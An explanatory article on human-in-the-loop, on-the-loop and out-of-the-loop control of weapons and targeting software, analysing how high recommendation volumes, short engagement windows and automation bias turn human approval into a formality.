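# Human-on-the-loop supervision of weapons and how it becomes nominal approval

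## What do in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop control mean?

Under human-on-the-loop supervision, a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot use force until a person commands it to. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets with nobody able to intervene in time. Governments and armed forces use these labels to describe how much of the decision to kill they leave to people. Since the war in Gaza began in 2023, the debate about human control has widened from weapons to software that recommends targets, where a person formally approves each strike but critics doubt that the approval gives people much control.

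The loop vocabulary comes from engineering. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the phrase is no longer useful, for reasons discussed below, but generals, ministers and campaigners still use it when they argue.

### The three kinds of control

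The usual definitions come from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. The Predator and Reaper drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan are clear examples. The aircraft sends images to a pilot, who may be on the other side of the world and who decides whether to fire. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, installed for testing along the border with the North in 2010, is harder to classify. It detects people by heat and motion, at up to two miles in daylight, and alerts a command centre, where soldiers can speak to the person and decide whether to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher. Human Rights Watch reported that the gun could not fire without that decision, but an engineering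 journal had described an automatic mode in which the robot makes the decision itself, which would make the same gun an out-of-the-loop weapon.

A human-on-the-loop weapon can select and attack targets while an operator oversees it and can override it. The US Patriot air defence system and the Navy's Aegis ship-defence system both work this way in their automatic modes. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) says these modes exist for air and missile raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. Both systems can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace.

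A person is on the loop only if they can stop the weapon as well as watch it. Germany's Mantis gun system, built to protect bases in Afghanistan, can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a projectile about three kilometres away, and its operator "only has to monitor" the process. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included the power to stop the process, so it is unclear whether the operator was on the loop.

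Human-out-of-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force without any human input or interaction. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but a history by Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, points to an exception, the CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979. Once moored and activated, it listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo with no further human oversight. Work rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low, because there was nothing civilian at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, gives two airborne examples. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s, and Russia's V2U, deployed in February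 2025, can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator.

### The Pentagon's categories

American officials use a different scheme, set out in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The directive also does not require a human in the loop.

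Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. According to Work, a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses its target after a person activates it.

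"Semi-autonomous" roughly corresponds to "in the loop", and "operator-supervised" to "on the loop". The terms differ in several ways, and people who overlook the differences misunderstand each other.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive counts supervised weapons as "autonomous" too, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) noted. The Pentagon therefore classes a Patriot battery in automatic mode, with an alert operator at the console, as an autonomous weapon, while Human Rights Watch calls it a human-on-the-loop weapon. The campaigners' umbrella term, "fully autonomous", covers supervised weapons only where the supervision is so thin that they are "effectively out-of-the-loop".

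The schemes also differ over how much the person must choose. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, and it lets an operator select a group instead of a single target. Work's example is the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small munitions over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, and each uses laser and infrared sensors to find its own armoured vehicle. The bomb is semi-autonomous because a person chose the column of vehicles, even though nobody chose the individual vehicles. Under the directive, the group must be specific, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones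 may then hunt for them one by one under the original approval.

Under the directive, intention matters as well as capability. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator on the loop supervising it. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target. If so, the users have put a person in the loop by procedure, and they could remove that person by changing the procedure, without changing the drone.

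Finally, the directive does not apply to mines, so it would not cover CAPTOR, one of Work's textbook autonomous weapons. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, and that exclusion has become more important than the one for mines.

These definitions date from the 2023 revision, which changed the categories little but cut several references to "control". According to Human Rights Watch (2023), an official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that President Trump ordered another rewrite on 5 June 2026, with a deadline in early September. No new text appears to have become public by early December.

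### Consent and veto

The two schemes agree on what happens when the person does nothing, which is the most important point for judging supervision. With a person in the loop, a strike needs that person's consent, so there is no strike if they are asleep, distracted or undecided. A person on the loop can veto a strike, but it goes ahead if they are asleep.

The typical human mistake depends on the type of control. An operator in the loop approves a wrong proposal. An operator on the loop fails to stop a wrong attack, perhaps by noticing too late or never looking. When nobody is in or on the loop, the mistake comes earlier, when someone activates the weapon in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

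| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's power | Consent | Veto | None after activation |
| If the person does nothing | No strike | Strike | Strike |
| Typical human error | Approving a wrong proposal | Failing to stop a wrong attack | Activating the weapon wrongly |
| Nearest US category | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous, unsupervised |
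| Fielded example | Reaper drone | Patriot in automatic mode | Harpy drone |

The number of wrong targets attacked can depend heavily on what happens when the operator does nothing. In a hypothetical case, a machine proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and the operator has time to examine 50. Those 50 include five of the wrong targets, and the operator recognises four. If attacks go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, four are stopped and six wrong targets are attacked. If each attack needs the operator's consent, and the operator approves only targets they have examined, just one wrong target is attacked, but the 50 unexamined targets are left alone, including 45 sound ones. Leaving that many sound targets alone would be intolerable for a ship under missile attack, which is why automatic modes exist, but it may be acceptable for a list of buildings to bomb next week.

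If the operator who must consent also approves the 50 unexamined proposals because most are probably fine, six wrong attacks go ahead, the same number as with the veto. The rule still requires a positive command for every strike, but that requirement no longer provides the protection it did.

Something close to this happens in defences against rockets. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. According to an Army publication, a human operator certifies each target, which suggests that the gun needs the operator's consent to fire. Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare quoted by Human Rights Watch, described the operator as having only "veto power", with half a second to use it and little inclination to challenge the machine. Researchers call the tendency to follow a machine's output with less checking than its accuracy warrants "automation bias". Israel's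 Iron Dome sends its operator a recommended response and waits for the command to fire. If the operator does nothing, no interceptor is launched, but the rocket may land, so the operator has a strong reason to approve.

A human command does not guarantee accuracy. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted, and people made most of those mistakes. He also cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose overloaded commanders shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. He concludes that better automation could reduce such errors. That may well be right for identifying aircraft, but his argument concerns the quality of the system's proposals and leaves open what a person adds once a proposal is on the screen.

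### Software that recommends, and people who sign

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions but cannot fire a weapon and leaves the formal decision to a person. DiNapoli describes three such programs that the US Army tested together in 2020. TITAN, a ground station, gathers data from many sources. Prometheus searches the data for threats and generates coordinates. FIRESTORM then matches each target with a weapon. Together they do much of the work that comes before an order to fire, but Directive 3000.09 does not govern them because they are not weapons.

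Software that recommends targets formally keeps a human in the loop, since nothing happens until somebody gives an order. But the label was made for drones and fits less well here, because a drone pilot who decides to fire is at least looking at the target, while somebody who approves a recommendation may have only what the software and the staff have put in the file. Even for actual weapons, the directive allows machines to identify potential targets, point them out to an operator and rank the selected ones, provided that the operator controls the decision to select. A machine can therefore do nearly all the work of selection without changing the system's category.

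People approve different things at different points in the targeting process. US doctrine divides this process into a cycle of six steps: the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, execution and assessment.

- During target development, analysts in the targeting cell (the staff who develop, check and pass on targets) decide that a person, building or vehicle is what the intelligence suggests, and nominate it.
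- A legal adviser judges whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.
- Specialists estimate the collateral damage, which depends on the weapon as well as the place.
- A commander with the necessary authority gives the final authorisation.

The last of these people can receive very little information. ISMLLW's *Targeting* (2018), a set of teaching slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, includes a sample target card for what appears to be a headquarters in Tripoli. It gives a target number, a description, a type of bomb, the desired effect and a collateral damage level of 5, the highest, at which planners must estimate casualties. The card lists "D:250, N:12", evidently the expected casualties by day and by night, and therefore restricts the attack to night. It summarises the intelligence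 behind the target in two abbreviations, for human sources and intercepted signals. A real file would hold more, but the card shows how one approval depends on another. The commander can compare the casualties expected by day and by night, and the lawyer can weigh the 12 expected at night against the value of a headquarters, but both rely on the targeting cell's judgement that the building is a headquarters. If the cell took that from the software without checking, four people have approved the strike without any of them verifying what the building is.

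The time available for review also matters. The 2007 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, the US targeting manual, distinguishes deliberate targeting, which handles planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets of opportunity. A bridge can be targeted deliberately because it will still be there days later. A rocket launcher that will drive off within minutes is a time-sensitive target, so the staff must handle it dynamically, through a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They face the same legal and civilian-harm questions but have much less time to answer them. A one-minute review may therefore be unavoidable for the launcher but hard to excuse for the bridge.

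### Nominal approval

Approval is nominal when a person formally gives it but would have done so whatever the evidence showed. Article 36, a campaign group that DiNapoli cites, gives the extreme example of an operator who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else. That operator is in the loop by every definition above, because no strike happens without the button press, yet the light alone determines when the button is pressed.

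Whether an approval is nominal depends on what the person would have done with different evidence, not on how quickly they approved or whether they agreed with the machine. An analyst who recognises a rocket launcher at a glance and approves within seconds has made a real decision if they would have refused when shown a school bus. An officer who reads a file for half an hour has not made a real decision if refusal is unthinkable in their headquarters. A single approval seldom shows what the person would have done with different evidence.

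One of DiNapoli's four objections to the loop is that a person counts as in it or on it whether "awake or asleep at the switch". He borrows three American law professors' list of nine roles that people play in automated decisions. A person in any of these roles counts equally as a human in the loop. The roles include correcting errors, slowing the process down, taking the blame, and simply being a "warm body" whose job survives.

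DiNapoli adds that the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but on the loop if it means keeping a distance from the car ahead. One American author holds that a human is always in the loop because humans wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. A former head of NATO, however, has counted a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. DiNapoli would drop these terms and ask instead whether someone can understand and shape what the system does.

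Once people agree on which decision they mean, the labels "in-the-loop", "on-the-loop" and "out-of-the-loop" are useful for specifying who has the authority to act and what happens if that person does not respond. They describe only authority, not how carefully anyone reviews a strike. When a ministry states that a person approves every strike, the statement is equally true whether its staff read every file or none.

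## How does a high volume of recommendations turn review into a formality?

Staff can read only as many files as they have time for. The time budget is the review time that staffing and volume leave for each recommendation, and simple arithmetic gives it:

Time budget in seconds = 3,600 × reviewers × share of the hour spent reviewing ÷ recommendations per hour

An officer who only reviews recommendations and receives 60 an hour has one minute for each. If the officer also spends half of every hour on briefings and calls, that falls to 30 seconds. If software then triples the number of recommendations and there are no extra staff, it falls to ten seconds.

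### A thousand decisions an hour

The best-known figure for volume is the US Army's hope of making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour with the Maven Smart System, as reported by Probasco (2024) in *Building the Tech Coalition*. The platform, which the army's 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop, combines satellite, drone and other data, marks possible targets and carries strike requests up the chain of command. At that rate, one reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and twenty reviewers sharing the work would have 72 seconds. The corps's targeting cell has roughly twenty people, and in exercises it matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war.

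| Recommendations an hour | One reviewer | Five reviewers | Twenty reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 250 | 14 seconds | 72 seconds | 4.8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 18 seconds | 72 seconds |

The 3.6 seconds comes from dividing an hour by the 1,000 decisions the army hoped to reach, so it isn't evidence of how long anyone has spent on a review. Those decisions also include dismissing targets, which may take only a moment when the screen shows an empty field. Probasco wrote of "firing units", which could share the work, whereas C4ISRNET, a defence news site, described the goal as helping "a commander" process 1,000 decisions. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, suggested in 2026 that US forces had reached the benchmark. It relied on a remark by the head of US Central Command, who said that work that once took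 hours or days now took seconds but gave no count of decisions. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the opening day of the war in Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which works out at about 42 an hour.

Even 72 seconds per recommendation is too generous, because it assumes that any one of the twenty people can approve a target alone. If they were spread evenly over the four stages of approval described earlier, from the targeting cell to the commander, each stage would have 18 seconds per recommendation. If one commander must authorise every target, that commander has 3.6 seconds for each, however many analysts work below. Giving every recommendation five minutes at just one stage would take 84 full-time reviewers.

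Defenders of the system reply that staff need less time because the software now does the drudgery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme, told an interviewer that before such tools people spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. If so, staff time could fall a good deal with no loss of scrutiny. Taken literally, though, 3 percent of a 2,000-person cell's time equals 60 people analysing full time, and 20 people now do the same job. Neither number is a careful measurement, and the software does some of the analysis too, but the numbers suggest that faster data-gathering cannot explain the whole reduction in staff. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence, the 20-person cell, measures productivity and does not show how many wrong targets a small cell lets through.

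### Why queues grow suddenly

The time budget is an average, and recommendations do not arrive evenly. Suppose one officer averages 30 seconds per review, and so can clear 120 an hour, but recommendations arrive at random and review times vary. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is 1 ÷ (120 − arrivals per hour).

At 60 recommendations an hour, the average time from arrival to decision is one minute. It rises to five minutes at 108 an hour and half an hour at 118, when an average of 59 recommendations are waiting or under review. The delay grows thirtyfold even though the workload less than doubles, because the officer catches up after bursts during lulls, and these disappear as arrivals approach 120 an hour. Above 120, the officer can't keep up, and the backlog grows for as long as the flow continues. If every review took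 exactly 30 seconds, the longest delays would be about half as long but would climb just as steeply.

A targeting cell can therefore seem to cope well until a small increase in volume overwhelms it. The resulting delay will also be conspicuous because the rest of the process has become faster. An officer told C4ISRNET that a "target pass", the digital handover of a target, now takes under a minute. By comparison, a reviewer with a half-hour backlog looks like the problem.

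### Waiting, dropping and hurrying

A cell that receives more recommendations than it can review must let targets wait, drop some or shorten the review.

Waiting does little harm when the target is fixed, but a mobile target may escape, and somebody will ask why nobody struck it. Dropping recommendations unread protects the quality of the remaining reviews, but someone has to choose which to drop and answer for that choice if a dropped target later kills soldiers. Both options leave evidence that a superior can see, either a backlog or a list of unexamined targets.

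An officer can shorten the review without a decision by anyone senior, by no longer opening the second image or by taking the analyst's summary on trust. The delay falls immediately. In the example above, at 118 recommendations an hour, cutting the average review from 30 seconds to 25 reduces the delay from half an hour to a little over two minutes, and cutting it to 20 seconds reduces the delay to less than one minute. The backlog disappears, and each approval carries the same signature as before. But the officer misses wrong recommendations that a fuller review would have caught, and these may come to light only after a strike, if at all. Review can become a formality without anyone intending it, because each officer deals with the queue on each busy day in the way that draws the fewest complaints.

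Shorter reviews can sometimes be as good as longer ones. An officer who spends ten seconds on each of 100 clear cases and two minutes on each of 18 doubtful ones finishes in about 53 minutes, and may well catch more errors than one who spends 30 seconds on every case and takes 59. But this works only if the officer can tell which cases are doubtful before studying them. Maven's models attach a confidence score to each possible detection, according to Vision of Humanity, and a hurried reviewer will be tempted to sort cases by that score. If so, false detections with high scores will get only ten seconds of review.

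### One person and many machines

For a person supervising machines on the loop, the load depends on how often each machine needs attention. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, two computer scientists who studied the control of robots, called the number of machines that one person can handle "fan-out":

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working acceptably again. If a robot runs alone for 90 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention, the operator can serve nine others while it runs. Its fan-out, the number of such robots one operator can handle, is therefore ten. For one operator to supervise 100 robots that each need ten seconds of attention, each would have to run alone for sixteen and a half minutes.

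At that limit the operator has no spare time. The formula assumes that the machines need attention in perfect rotation. When they need it at random times, queues form again, so the practical number is lower. The formula also concerns keeping machines usefully at work, which is easier than judging what they are about to attack. Better navigation lengthens neglect time, but the power to fire can shorten it drastically. If a weapon can go from detecting a target to attacking it in six seconds, a supervisor who wants a chance to stop every wrong attack cannot look away for longer than that. With two seconds for each look, the fan-out is four, no matter how well the weapon navigates.

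### What happened with a hundred robots

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in April 2026 that on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions", partly because decision windows are short and machines act faster than people can think. However, the best field evidence on the number of machines supervised suggests otherwise.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET in which small ground robots and drones searched mock towns on US Army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and moved around a model of the town, with no direct view of the robots. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and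 an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100. A value of 60 or more counted as overload.

Over twelve shifts the algorithm produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377, about 3 percent, reached the overload threshold. Overload was worse on the day when distinguished visitors came and the team tried to launch everything at once, with 70 of 432 estimates, or 16 percent, in the overload range during the first 35 minutes of the shift. The longest unbroken period of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, on a different day, while the communications network was failing. The paper's abstract describes overload as frequent, which seems at odds with 3 percent. Adams explained in a news item from Oregon State University (2024) that the commanders crossed the threshold often "but just for a few minutes at a time". They crossed it in eight of the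 twelve shifts and still carried out their missions.

Fan-out helps to explain how they managed, because each robot needed very little of the commander's time. The commander would order a group to survey a building, and the software chose suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes and flew home when their batteries ran low. The commander seldom steered a robot, and much of the mission came from a plan prepared beforehand.

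The workload rose when commanders could not rely on the automatic allocation. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software was mixing real and simulated drones. The commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake might endanger people near the launch area. When commanders had to select vehicles one by one, they could not attend to anything broader. This matters for weapons because a supervisor must check individual machines when they may be wrong.

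There are other reasons for caution. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model, although watching was a large part of the job. The "one human" also had colleagues who changed batteries, watched for safety and relayed messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account of an OFFSET swarm, lists five human roles, including a commander who set objectives and an operator who reported to the commander.

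The study's most serious limit is that printed tags, like large barcodes, stood in for hostile fighters, civilians and bombs. The robots read the tags with their cameras and looked them up in a table, so nobody had to decide whether a figure in a doorway was a combatant. Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition might add to the workload. They measured the commanders' workload but not how many wrong attacks the commanders would have stopped. The same caution applies to a Chinese broadcast of January 2026, described by Vision of Humanity, that showed one soldier operating 200 drones.

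Even so, the study is good evidence that supervision need not fail when the machines outnumber the person by a hundred to one. A trained commander can direct a large swarm when the robots can safely be left alone. Whether the commander could also review a large swarm's choice of targets is a separate question, and the time available for each review gives much less reason for optimism.

### How consent becomes a veto

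High volume can change the kind of control as well as its quality. Suppose an officer in the loop must approve 200 recommendations in an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each. The staff group them into ten lists of 20, so the officer has six minutes per list. The officer spends two minutes on each of three targets, finds nothing wrong and signs for all 20. At that rate, the officer approves all 200 recommendations after reading only 30 files.

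For the other 170 targets, the officer's silence had the same effect as approval, as it would under a veto. Because the staff had changed the unit of approval from a single target to a list, any target that nobody questioned was approved. Software can go further by ticking every box in advance, or by letting a request pass without a signature once a timer runs out.

Reading a sample is a reasonable way to check a batch if finding an error has consequences for the whole batch, as when a factory rejects a consignment because the sample failed. But small samples miss many errors. If two of the 20 targets on a list are wrong, an officer who reads three at random has only a 28 percent chance of coming across either of them. And if the officer finds one but only removes it and approves the rest, the check protects only the people at that address.

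A minimum review time would do little to prevent this. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Two full-time reviewers would be enough to meet that requirement for 1,000 recommendations an hour.

### How a veto becomes spectatorship

An operator on the loop starts with a veto but can lose the practical ability to use it. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, traced this change in air defence, where automatic modes have existed for decades. They catalogued 28 systems from open sources and examined in detail several incidents in which crews shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They concluded that operators moved from active control to passive supervision as designers handed more tasks to the machine, and that the operators' remaining job is both minimal and "impossibly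 complex".

The operator has little to do because the machine does nearly everything. The crew of a Patriot battery in automatic mode have only a few seconds to use their veto. Several short-range guns and missile systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly engage a target about six seconds after detecting it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whom Bode and Watts quote, writes that the formal requirement for human control can amount to little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

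A useful veto is difficult because the operator must notice that a track differs from the hundreds the system classified correctly, understand why the software might have misread it, and act before the missile launches. Patriot's battle-management software has more than 3.5 million lines of code. The US Army had also become so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley concludes that reliable supervision of such a system is "an unreasonable performance expectation".

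Too little work can do as much damage as too much. A crew may watch a quiet screen for hours and then face several fast tracks at once. Their hourly time budget would look ample because the formula spreads a few busy seconds over a long idle watch. Bode and Watts report that poor vigilance from having too little to do contributed to the Patriot friendly-fire shootings of 2003. By contrast, none of the OFFSET commanders' workload estimates fell low enough to count as underload, probably because they were constantly giving orders, which also kept them familiar with what the swarm was doing.

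Bode and Watts support a treaty requiring meaningful human control, and they chose their detailed cases because something had gone terribly wrong. The cases show how supervision fails, but not how often, or how many attacks operators have quietly stopped. Their account of the mechanism is still persuasive, and it shows a limit to what extra staff can achieve. When a cell has too many recommendations, adding reviewers gives each one more time per recommendation. But when a single missile engagement lasts six seconds, adding a second operator doesn't give either of them more time to judge it.

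## Do people check the recommendations of a machine they trust?

Giving reviewers more time for each recommendation helps only if they spend it on the evidence. Someone who has watched a machine be right several hundred times tends to look less closely the next time. This is sensible up to a point, because checking is tiring and nearly always confirms what the machine proposed. Psychologists have studied the habit since the 1990s, often with pilots, and a few researchers have since tested for it in military tasks. The results only partly support the common picture of soldiers approving whatever the machine recommends.

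### How trust takes the place of checking

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did much to establish the idea of automation bias, which leads to errors of commission and omission. A reviewer commits an error of commission by approving a strike because the software has mistaken a bakery for an arms store, and an error of omission by overlooking the clinic next door because the software gave no warning. In a 1999 experiment with Mark Burdick, they gave students a simulated flight task and gave some of them a reliable but imperfect automated aid. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its advice even when it contradicted other instruments that they knew to be accurate. Students without the aid did better at the monitoring. Omission is the greater danger for an operator on the loop, but an operator in the loop can also overlook the clinic if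 the file leaves it out.

Complacency, in which an operator assumes that all is well and stops looking at the raw data, is closely related to automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the research in 2010, traced both problems to attention. People with several jobs to do at once give less attention to whichever job the machine seems to be handling, and sometimes look straight at contrary evidence without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that training does not reliably prevent them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reaches a similar conclusion about aviation, where interface design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

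People who watch for a rare signal also generally miss more the longer they watch, and their performance can start to decline within half an hour. A Patriot crew may have to watch an almost blank screen for much longer than that. A targeting cell is busier, but after thirty-nine sound files in a shift, the fortieth looks much the same.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation gradually erodes the skills of the people who supervise it. Designers give the routine cases to the machine and keep a person to take over when it fails. That person gets the hardest cases with the least practice, because practice used to come from the routine ones. An analyst who spent years matching phones to people by hand knows how a match goes wrong, but a successor who has only read finished files may not, and extra review time won't teach them. If Bainbridge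 is right, new targeting software will look safest in its first years, while the people checking it still remember how to do the work themselves.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that an overseer must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. They warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

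### Why a better machine's errors are harder to catch

Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and always exposes an error. If the machine is wrong once in ten recommendations, the reviewer finds an error about every 20 minutes, often enough to stay suspicious. If it is wrong once in a hundred, the reviewer finds one every three hours or so. If it is wrong once in a thousand, the reviewer finds one about every 33 hours, which is most of a working week, and the checks in between seem to have been a waste of time.

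When errors are rare, a reviewer also finds it harder to believe a sign of one. Suppose something looks odd in 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of sound ones. If the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, 80 wrong recommendations and 90 sound ones in every 1,000 will look odd, so the reviewer's doubts are justified nearly half the time. If the machine is wrong only 1 percent of the time, 8 wrong ones and 99 sound ones will look odd, and a reviewer who acts on every doubt will block about twelve sound strikes for each wrong one. Oddities still distinguish wrong recommendations from sound ones as well as before, but colleagues will complain, and the reviewer will learn to ignore them.

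*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people in experiments made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An aid that sometimes fails visibly keeps its users alert. Better software also tends to remove the obvious mistakes first, leaving those that Kahn and colleagues call "plausible but false".

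A more accurate machine can still be preferable even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If a machine is wrong 10 percent of the time and reviewers catch 80 percent of its errors, they miss 20 wrong strikes in every 1,000 recommendations. If a machine is wrong 1 percent of the time and they catch only 30 percent of its errors, they miss seven, although they stop only three wrong strikes instead of 80.

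The advantage can still disappear. If a commander responds to the better machine by tripling the number of recommendations, 21 wrong strikes get through, one more than before. The advantage can also disappear when conditions change. An enemy who learns how the software works may start swapping phones or vehicles, and the error rate may climb back to 10 percent while the reviewers keep checking as if it were 1 percent. If they catch 30 percent of the errors, 70 wrong strikes get through in every 1,000 recommendations. Reviewers are most useful when the error rate rises like this, but long experience with a reliable machine prepares them poorly for it.

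### Choosing a missile, with and without advice

An early military experiment tested whether a computer should give advice at all. In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. The navy expected that a single strike might involve up to 128 missiles. When a new target appeared, somebody would have to choose which missile to send.

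Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half and gave each two problems on paper. A grid listed the missiles that could reach a new target and the time left to decide. In one problem, a shaded circle beside each missile also showed how well the computer's formula rated it. For half of the students, the problem included intelligence that the formula could not take into account, which made the top-rated missile the wrong choice.

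The students decided significantly faster with the ratings but no more accurately overall. They generally chose correctly when the computer's choice was right and made more mistakes when it was wrong. They took no longer over wrong advice than over right advice, which suggests that the conflicting intelligence did not make many of them stop and think.

This evidence is modest because each student made only one decision with the ratings, and the problems with wrong advice also contained an extra fact to weigh, which may have made them harder anyway. Cummings and Guerlain accept that their test does not establish cause and effect, but they thought the risk serious enough to drop the ratings from the next prototype, which was to list the available missiles and leave the choice to the operator. They also cite a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which pilots with an aid did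 better than those without one when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong.

The students in the Tomahawk experiment only had to match missiles to targets. Someone else had already decided that the targets were legitimate.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

A much larger experiment tested only target identification. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and several American allies. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They completed five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then judged ten partly hidden aircraft with either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

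In most rounds, the participant then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random. The control rounds had no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, those who knew almost nothing about AI switched about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a little knowledge and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as distrust among complete novices, overconfidence among beginners and sounder judgement among the experienced.

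The curve alone cannot show that, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Someone who rarely switches may be resisting bad advice or ignoring good advice. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at people who had done badly in practice and compared changes that corrected a mistake with changes that introduced one. Among those who knew least about AI, about half of the changes were corrections, so the advice introduced about as many mistakes as it corrected. Among those who knew most, nearly 70 percent were corrections.

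Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
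| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which they switched to a wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Adjusted probability of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The last row is a better guide to what people do when the machine is wrong, because it covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, do not overlap.

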